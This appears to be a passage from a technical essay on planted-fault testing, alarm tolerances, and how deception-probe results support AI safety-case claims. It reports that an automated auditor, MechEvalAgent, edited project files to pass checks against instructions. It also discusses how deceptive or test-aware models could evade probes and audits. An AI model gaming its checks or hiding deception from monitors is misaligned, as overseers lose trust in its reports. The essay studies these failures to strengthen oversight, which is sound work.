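Planting faults of several sizes is more informative than planting faults of one size. Schuemie and colleagues started with 52 outcomes that no depression treatment should cause, then added simulated cases so that one treatment appeared to multiply the risk by 1.5, 2 or 4, creating up to 156 planted effects for each pair of treatments. They used the errors in their estimates for both the original outcomes and the planted effects to adjust their confidence intervals. The simulated cases reproduced the influence of recorded patient characteristics, but couldn't reproduce the influence of anything missing from the records.

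*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested a language model as an auditor of models that predict death or dependency. The researchers reversed the effect of one variable in each of eight models, and the auditor could only query the models. It found seven of the reversed effects in all three runs and missed the eighth every time, while an ordinary audit script found all eight. The missed flaw had the smallest effect on the patients it applied to, though the auditor did find another whose effect was almost as small.

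Planted faults can also show which check detects which problem. *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors* leaves the prior out of a simple Stan model. Each of the four chains then had between 408 and 497 divergences, which occur when the sampler's steps are too coarse for the shape of the distribution. Another Stan check, which can detect poorly explored tails, gave no warning.

Checks can catch planted faults far more often than real ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers that score badly on its checks. Its rule-based checks caught every planted error of the kinds they targeted. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the answers that were actually wrong, along with 35.7% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 30% of all answers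 are wrong, about 27% of the answers that pass are still wrong.

The real errors were often of a kind nobody had planted. Venkat and Anjali give the example of a question about how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The true answer is 213, but a sensible query returns 2 because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago. The query runs without an error, the column exists, and the count is arithmetically correct.

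*CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting failures of AI agents, sets conditions that make planted faults more realistic. Each fault must match a documented type of failure, and people must confirm that a sample of the faults are real. The altered runs must also resemble normal ones overall, and a simple program shouldn't be able to find traces of the alteration. Otherwise, a check could score well by detecting the alteration instead of the fault. These conditions help, but they don't cover faults that nobody has thought of.

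DO-330, a 2011 aviation standard, covers software tools used to develop and test aircraft software. Developers have to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output in another way. A tool that could introduce an error into the aircraft's software generally faces stricter requirements than one that could only fail to find an error. Qualification applies only to a particular version of the tool in a stated environment and use. Similarly, a detection rate measured on one model and layer may not hold for another, and designers should repeat the planted-fault tests after changing the sampler.

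### Tolerances and multiple alarms

Almost every check needs a tolerance, because rounding and sampling noise make valid measurements miss their targets slightly. The tolerance can be set by running the check on many valid cases. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) did this for a pipeline that validates files describing crystal structures. The researchers ran 500 random batches and recorded counts, such as the number of files that a validator rejected. For each count, they treated the range seen in 98% of the batches as normal. They then planted faults, and every faulty batch had at least one count outside its normal range. They also included 15 unaltered batches, some of them unusual but genuine, to test whether an agent could distinguish them from the faulty ones.

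A 98% range gives each check a false alarm rate of about 2%. If a tool runs 20 independent checks at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a valid run is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\% .$$

Users who see an alarm in a third of their valid runs will soon ignore it. Lowering each check's false alarm rate to 0.1% brings the combined rate back to 2%, but each check then misses more faults. Suppose a check's result follows a bell curve and a fault shifts it by three standard errors. The check catches 83% of such faults at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 46% at 0.1%. A few checks that target the most likely failures may therefore be more useful than a long list.

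The right tolerance also depends on the amount of data and on the purpose. The current threshold for Pareto-$k$, which *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives for $S$ samples, is

$$\min\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{\log_{10} S},\; 0.7\right),$$

or 0.5 for 100 samples and 0.7 for more than about 2,200. Stan accepts an $\hat R$ of up to 1.1 in the early stages of building a model, when a rough answer is enough, and reserves 1.01 for final results. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide what will count as a null result before they run a negative control. Anyone who chooses the tolerance after seeing the result can make almost any check pass.

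### Tuning until the alarm stops

A user who gets an alarm can also change the tool's settings and try again. Suppose a check catches 88% of invalid measurements, and a user tries up to ten settings and keeps the first result that passes. If the outcomes are independent, an invalid measurement fails all ten times with probability $0.88^{10} \approx 28\%$, so the detection rate falls from 88% to 28%. If 30% of measurements were invalid to begin with, about 24% of those that eventually pass are invalid.

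Users of Stan, a tool for Bayesian statistics, can often reduce the number of divergences by raising a setting called adapt_delta, which makes the sampler take smaller steps. Stan's guide says that this has become the first thing many people try, but recommends it only as a last resort. It also suggests returning to the default while looking for the cause, because more divergences can make the problem easier to find. *When MCMC fails* (2021), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, objects to the related habit of simply running the sampler for longer, because trouble with the computation often means that the model is wrong. *Convergence problems*, a planning note by Stan's developers, likewise says that the goal with warnings is not to "make them go away".

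Some checks fail because of bad settings. For example, integrated gradients with too few steps fails its additivity check, and adding steps corrects the attributions as well as the sum. Users need a way to tell a fix like this from a change that only makes the check pass.

Planting a fault again under the new settings can show whether they fixed the problem or disabled the check. With more steps, integrated gradients still fails the check if a planted bug doubles one attribution, so the check still works. In the heat-flow example, a planted saddle would have shown that the higher noise level $\sigma$ had disabled the check for negative LLC estimates.

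The safest procedure is to tune on one set of cases, freeze the settings, and report the results on another. Venkat and Anjali revised their scoring rule after studying the first benchmark, then froze the code, thresholds and hypotheses before generating any answers on a second one. The new rule gave more weight to whether five sampled answers agreed with the one shown to the user. On the second benchmark, it withheld 8.8% of correct answers, compared with 49.0% under the old rule. They also reported that another preregistered check, which flagged empty results, missed its target.

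### What the tool should do when a check fails

When a check fails, the tool should return an empty result rather than a number with a warning. The warning is easily lost when someone copies the number into a table or another program reads it. An empty result forces the next person to find out what happened.

The tool should still save the raw value separately, because it is useful for diagnosis and needed for calculating averages. If noise alone makes some estimates negative and the tool withholds only those, the average of the rest will be too high, as it was for heritability. The tool should therefore withhold the average too, or calculate it from all the raw values once someone has shown that noise explains the negative ones.

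A log should record every attempt, including the settings, random seed, software version and result of each check. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell a measurement that passed on the first attempt from one that passed on the tenth. Stan's *diagnose* command is a partial model, because it reads the saved output files and prints a separate verdict for each check, so a colleague can repeat the diagnosis without running the sampler again. In the guide's example, the command finds no problems after the user rewrites the model in a mathematically equivalent form that is easier to sample from.

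Returning no value will annoy people who need only a rough answer. Stan returns the estimates with warnings, and according to its guide, a few warnings may not matter early in a project. A reasonable compromise is to let users explicitly request the raw value and to log each request.

### Automated audits of interpretability research

Checks inside a tool can't catch mistakes in how researchers use it or describe its results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right but couldn't be compared because the papers used different methods. Lan and colleagues propose shared guidelines and a public platform for replications and negative results, but warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

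Some of this auditing is already automatic. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) introduced MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, or 77%, and 51 that the experts had missed.

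If the agent and the experts had found failures independently, both would have missed about $51 \times 20/67 \approx 15$ more. The true number is probably higher, since a failure that is hard for one to find is likely to be hard for the other. The estimate also assumes that all 51 extra failures are real. The experts rated the agent's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, which supports this, but the experts were three of the paper's authors.

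In one project, an AI agent studying the name-completion task concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. MechEvalAgent flagged the contradiction. In another project, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Running the code improved agreement with the experts, which was above 80% for the full system but averaged only about 45% for versions that couldn't run code or could read only the report.

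An automated auditor can also tamper with its own checks. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although it had been instructed not to. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to files and monitoring changes. They also counted a check as passed only if it passed in all three runs, which catches more failures but produces more false alarms.

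*DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) audits the descriptions of 16,384 SAE features in Gemma-2-9B. Three language models described each feature, and three metrics scored each description. The paper's system, also called DECODE, shows experts where the descriptions agree and uses a classifier to extend the experts' judgments to features they haven't inspected. With score thresholds alone, 58% of the features with no coherent pattern counted as well explained, and only 10% were correctly identified. Individual experts using DECODE correctly identified 67% to 87% of them.

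The experts' overall results were less impressive. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights each type of failure equally, the thresholds scored 0.36 and individual experts scored 0.37 to 0.41. Combining three experts raised the score to 0.62, but this comparison favours the group because the test contained only features that at least one expert had inspected by hand, so the group never had to rely on the classifier. The individuals' manual labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the labels that the classifier extended to other features scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The weak point was therefore the automatic labelling, which covered most of the 16,384 features.

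Comparing features side by side revealed a failure that scoring each one separately could not. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's description was accurate, but the division between the two features was arbitrary.

AI agents that do interpretability research are harder to check, because they may already know the published answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on the parts of a circuit and describes what each part does. Its descriptions matched published ones fairly well across six tasks. But when asked about the name-completion circuit, Claude could list the components and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. During the analysis, the agent had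 never mentioned recognising the task, so the known-answer test had looked valid.

Haklay and colleagues then introduced a fault by mixing the experimental results with a scrambled copy. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain the fall, though it may explain why the agent did so well before it. The agent may also have recovered the real pattern from the mixture.

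They also devised an invariance check that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's groupings of heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit averaged 0.03 on this test, compared with −0.28 for random groupings and 0.21 for the published grouping. The check can show that heads belong together, but a group could pass even if the agent's description of what its heads do was completely wrong.

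## Using checked measurements in a safety case

An assumption check is useful only if its result reaches the people who rely on the measurement. In a safety case, those people may see only a claim such as "the model does not deceive its users", with the measurement supporting it in an appendix.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case connects claims to evidence through an argument. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this coding assistant won't secretly insert flaws into the company's software". Evidence includes test results, measurements and records of past use. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by dividing a broad claim into narrower ones that the evidence can support directly.

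A defeater is a stated reason why the argument might fail. Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a transcript in which the assistant inserted a flaw. Others are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, if a probe is broken, its reading doesn't support the claim, although the claim may still be true.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists defeaters that reviewers found in a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, which is when a model secretly works against its developers. Two reviewers examined separate branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work. They labelled each defeater with the number of the claim it challenged, so readers can see which parts of the case are in doubt.

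One defeater concerned the claim at the top of the case, "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument covered only harm through scheming, in a particular kind of deployment inside a company, so the reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments about other routes to harm. They also objected that a model could cause severe harm without situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances), because its prompt might supply the information it needs. Neither objection is about the accuracy of a measurement, and even accurate measurements can't support a claim that is broader than the argument.

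### From a probe reading to a claim about deception

Suppose developers train a linear probe on labelled examples of honest and deceptive responses. The probe gives each response a score from 0 to 1 and flags any score above 0.5. They run it on 10,000 responses from a new model, and the highest score is 0.31. In their safety case, they state that the model does not deceive its users.

Getting from 0.31 to that claim takes five steps, each with its own assumption:

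| Conclusion | Assumption | How the assumption could fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The probe flagged nothing | The program reads the same layer and word position as in the probe's training | A software update shifts the position by one word |
| The activations show no sign of deception | The new model represents deception in the way the probe learned | Further training has changed the representation |
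| The model did not deceive anyone in the test | The labelled examples cover the kind of deception that matters | The examples contain only lies that a prompt requested |
| The model does not deceive in situations like those tested | A deceptive model would have had a reason to deceive in the test | Every question was one that such a model would answer honestly |
| The model does not deceive its users | The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | The model recognises the test |

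In all five cases, the probe could still return scores between 0 and 0.31, which would pass a range check. A coherence check wouldn't help much either, since a probe can score a statement and its negation consistently while measuring something other than deception. If each of the five assumptions independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 59% chance that all of them were true.

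There is evidence that some of these assumptions fail in practice. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a sparse autoencoder feature for refusal that researchers identified in chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model. In Cooney's tests of lie detectors, activation probes that had worked on prompted lies were much less accurate on models trained to lie.

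Lee and colleagues also give an example of training data that leaves a label ambiguous. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to them could represent either doctors or men. Similarly, if all the deceptive examples in a probe's training data involve role-play, the probe may have learned to detect role-play. More generally, a model's training or behaviour may affect a tool's readings.

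### Claims of absence

When a probe raises an alarm, someone can read the flagged response and judge whether the model was lying, but when it raises none, there is no particular response to inspect. The probe will raise no alarms if the model is honest, but also if the model is deceptive and the probe is reading the wrong layer. Developers also hope for no alarms, so they have less reason to question that result.

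Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a probe has a 70% chance of working on any given model. A working probe flags 90% of deceptive models, a broken one flags none, and neither flags honest models. On average, 63 of the 100 deceptive models are flagged and 37 are not. An unflagged model therefore still has a 37 in 937 chance of being deceptive, or about 4%.

A more accurate probe would hardly reduce that figure. Even if working probes caught every deceptive model, 30 of the remaining 930 would still be deceptive, or about 3%, because 30% of the probes are broken. Confirming that the 90% probe works on the model in question would reduce the risk to 10 in 910, or about 1%. In this example, developers would gain more from testing the probe on the new model than from making it more accurate on the old ones.

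A similar calculation shows what 10,000 responses without an alarm can establish. Let $p$ be the share of responses that are deceptive, and let $s$ be the probe's sensitivity, the share of deceptive responses that it flags. If there are no false alarms, the chance that the probe flags none of $n$ responses is

$$(1 - ps)^n \approx e^{-nps}.$$

This chance is below 5% when $nps$ is greater than about 3, so with 95% confidence,

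$$p < \frac{3}{ns}.$$

Testing 10,000 responses with a perfect probe puts an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of deceptive responses. With 40% sensitivity the limit is 7.5 in 10,000, and with 5% sensitivity it is 60 in 10,000. If the sensitivity is zero, there is no limit, however many responses the developers test. The calculation also assumes that the tested responses are a random sample of those the model will give in use.

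Developers can estimate $s$ by adding responses in which the same model is known to deceive. They can also check whether the probe flags too few honest responses. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them during validation, it should wrongly flag about ten in a new set of 10,000, and the chance of it flagging none is about 1 in 22,000. If it flagged none, that would suggest that the probe was no longer working as it had during validation, or that the new responses were unlike those used to validate it.

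Experiments that intervene on a model have the same difficulty. Researchers may remove the activations thought to represent deception and find that the model's behaviour doesn't change. Lin and Liu point out that this can happen because the model spreads the information over many components. If any one of ten directions is enough to carry it, removing a single direction has no effect.

### Anthropic's reports on its own methods

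Anthropic's risk reports discuss what its methods might miss. For its October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic obtained written reviews from an internal team and METR, an independent evaluator. Both reviewers agreed with the report's assessment of the risk level but questioned some of its arguments and evidence.

In a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes several person-weeks of open-ended work by interpretability researchers. Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that this work would have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. But it does not think the work would be likely to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers didn't study. Stating these limits helps readers, but they are expert judgements rather than measured detection rates.

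The same report does include tests on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained or prompted to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated audit identified concerning behaviour in 7 of 10 models. In another, it identified all four misaligned models as less aligned than ordinary ones, though a brief manual review also found some concerning behaviour in the ordinary models. In a third, a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two benign ones.

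These results describe whole audits and don't show how well the interpretability tools work by themselves. The samples are also small. A method that catches only half of all saboteurs would find three out of three about one time in eight, and 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 39%. The report acknowledges that Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or its most capable models.

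Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that researchers had trained to insert bugs into code, but only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit "did not detect this model", although separate monitoring of the model's activity did. Anthropic considers this consistent with its view that an audit may miss behaviour that rarely or never appears in the situations the audit covers. The failure also shows why success in detecting some planted faults can't be assumed to carry over to others.

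The report describes an interpretability method for testing whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers suppressed internal representations related to that recognition and measured the model's behaviour again. Some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The effects on deception and power-seeking were limited.

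The limited effect on deception could mean that the model is honest whether or not it recognises a test, or that it still recognised the tests enough to keep hiding something. The increase in misuse shows that the intervention had some effect, but not that it would expose hidden deception. Anthropic acknowledges that "we do not have direct evidence that realism steering would reliably detect such misalignment", and relies mainly on monitoring real use inside the company to address the problem.

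Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument as numbered claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. In each of the four, such misalignment is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the main claim is stronger than any of the claims supporting it.

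This is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are independent enough. But a model good at hiding its goals could undermine at least two of them, the clean record of earlier models and the current assessment. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to the August report for the argument. An argument can carry over to a new model more easily than a detection rate can, because developers need to measure the rate again for each model. These documents all come from Anthropic, so they are not evidence of what other developers do.

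### A rule for disclosing assumptions

Safety cases may also rely on published interpretability research. Lin and Liu's audit of May 2026 found no dedicated section on the assumptions behind causal claims in any of its 30 papers, but its two coders worked from abstracts, which can't contain such a section. The smaller audit of ten papers is better evidence because its coder searched the main text, although there was only one coder.

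The two coders also often disagreed about how much the papers disclosed. They gave the same rating to 57% of them, when chance alone would have produced about 42%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.57 - 0.42}{1 - 0.42} \approx 0.26,$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. That may be part of the explanation, but abstracts may also be too short to rate reliably. The coders' disagreements affected another result too. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved them, between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately stating the necessary assumptions.

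Their proposed rule doesn't depend on these counts. It asks the authors of a paper to:

1. State in the abstract whether they are claiming a cause or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
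5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Anyone using the well-known circuit that completes sentences with the right name in a safety case would have to state that the circuit includes every route by which the model does the task, and that patching doesn't activate a dormant route. They would also have to defend using the difference between two logits to measure the behaviour.

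The fourth requirement is weaker than an assumption check, because authors can meet it by describing a possible test without running it. That may be enough for an exploratory paper, but a safety case needs the test result because someone will make a decision based on the claim.

### Disagreement over interpretability as safety evidence

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that people keep AI out of many high-stakes uses because they can't see inside it well enough to set limits on its behaviour. With better interpretability, developers might be able to block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) systematically instead of finding them one at a time.

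Lee and colleagues agree that interpretability could be a form of evaluation, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They describe a model for grading knee X-rays that first predicted medical concepts and performed significantly better when experts corrected them. But they say many current methods fall short. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change has different effects on similar inputs, and several features can seem to control the same behaviour.

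By their standard, "the probe found no deception" is a poor claim, because no stated result would refute it. A better claim is "the probe will flag at least 80% of the false statements this model makes about its own actions," because developers can test it by planting such statements and counting how many the probe flags.

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has more modest goals for the field. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it can validate on current ones. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes a simple, boring technique that works, and recommended using them within "a portfolio of different things".

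It makes sense to use a portfolio of methods because proving that a model is not deceptive is difficult. To rule out deception by inspection alone, researchers would have to explain nearly everything in the model that could affect its behaviour. Current tools leave large parts of the model unexplained, any of which might matter. A probe can still add evidence if it catches some cases that other methods miss.

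Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that permission to deploy an AI system for a particular use should depend on external checks of that use. They compare this to licensing surgeons, who need examinations, supervised practice and monitoring, but don't have to explain how their brains reach each decision. In their view, understanding a model's mechanisms provides useful evidence, but it is neither necessary when people can check the outputs independently nor sufficient when nobody is monitoring the system. They cite a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between the detection of hazard information in a model's activations and the model's output behaviour.

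Konrad and colleagues' argument is strongest for tasks with outputs that people can check, such as a calculation or a diagnosis that later tests confirm. It is less persuasive for deception, because a deceptive model might pass the external checks too. They cite a finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from real ones with a score of 0.83, where chance is 0.5 and people scored 0.92. Evidence from inside the model would be most valuable for detecting deception, but that is also where researchers have the fewest known answers for validating a tool. For now, an alarm from a deception probe can justify further investigation, but the absence of one shouldn't be the main reason for deploying a model.

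### Passed checks and false assurance

A safety case with twenty passed checks may look more convincing than one with two, even if the twenty rarely catch anything. Requiring more disclosure could make this worse. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill in the required section with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. They also provide templates for authors to copy, which make it easier to comply with the rule, even without much thought.

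In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that, because of time pressure and AI-written documents, a whole safety case may appear coherent even when the people responsible don't understand it. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain, challenge and revise the argument, and that they record what they don't understand and whether it matters. They devised tests of this understanding for a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

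Reporting detection rates makes it harder to impress readers with a list of weak checks. A reader who sees "all twenty checks passed" can't tell how much the result is worth. If the safety case adds that the checks together caught only 12 of 40 planted faults, the reader can see that passing should hardly change their opinion.

A detection rate can also mislead if it combines different kinds of fault. Suppose a set of checks catches 38 of 40 runs in which the probe reads the wrong layer, but none of 10 runs with an unfamiliar kind of deception. The overall rate is 76%, even though the checks missed every run with the more important fault. A safety case should therefore give the detection rate for each kind of fault separately, with the number of trials.

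Konrad and colleagues use a rule that would help here. They rate a deployment on six requirements, including monitoring, accountability and a procedure for withdrawing permission. The lowest rating decides the result, so strong monitoring can't make up for having nobody accountable. Applying the same rule to the ten runs with unfamiliar deception would give a detection rate of zero instead of 76%. However, Konrad and colleagues record each requirement only as met or unmet, which could itself become a box-ticking exercise.

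Even separate rates don't cover faults that nobody thought to plant, such as many of the real errors in the study of database queries. The rates limit false assurance by showing readers what the developers tested, but they don't establish that the developers tested the right things.

### What to record for each measurement

Suppose the developers of the deception probe test it on the new model before making their claim. They plant 200 false statements and 50 misleading omissions, in which the model leaves out a fact that the user needs. The record could look like this:

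| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Highest score 0.31 in 10,000 responses sampled from ordinary use, with a threshold of 0.5 set in advance |
| Assumptions | The probe reads the intended activations, works on this model, and covers the relevant kinds of deception. The test gives the model reasons to deceive, and it behaves the same way in use |
| Checks passed | The probe flagged 180 of 200 planted false statements and none of 1,000 honest responses |
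| Check failed | The probe flagged only 12 of 50 misleading omissions |
| Not checked | Whether the model recognised the test, and whether it would lie without instructions |
| Discarded runs | One run that read the wrong layer, and one that crashed after 4,000 responses with a highest score of 0.44 |
| Claim withdrawn | "The model does not deceive its users" |

The record should give the reason for each discarded run and any results that run produced, along with the settings and versions already in the tool's log. The crashed run in this example had a higher top score than the run the developers kept. That score was still below the threshold, but a reader should be able to see it.

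The developers can replace the withdrawn claim with a narrower one. With a sensitivity of 90%, the earlier formula gives an upper limit of about 3.3 deceptive responses in 10,000, so they could claim that false statements like the planted ones occur in fewer than about 4 of every 10,000 responses sampled from ordinary use. This claim doesn't cover omissions, and it still depends on the assumptions they didn't check.

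Developers should state in the case which claim each check supports before anyone runs the check. Otherwise, they may decide after a failure that the check wasn't important. If a check fails and they withdraw the claim, any broader claim that relied on it also needs new support. Numbering the claims makes these consequences easier to trace. When Barrett and colleagues developed the case for the fictional robotics company, they withdrew an inherited justification about oversight and revised the related defeaters. After a failed check, the developers of the deception probe would likewise have to withdraw any claim that the model is safe to deploy because it doesn't deceive its users, unless they had other evidence for it.
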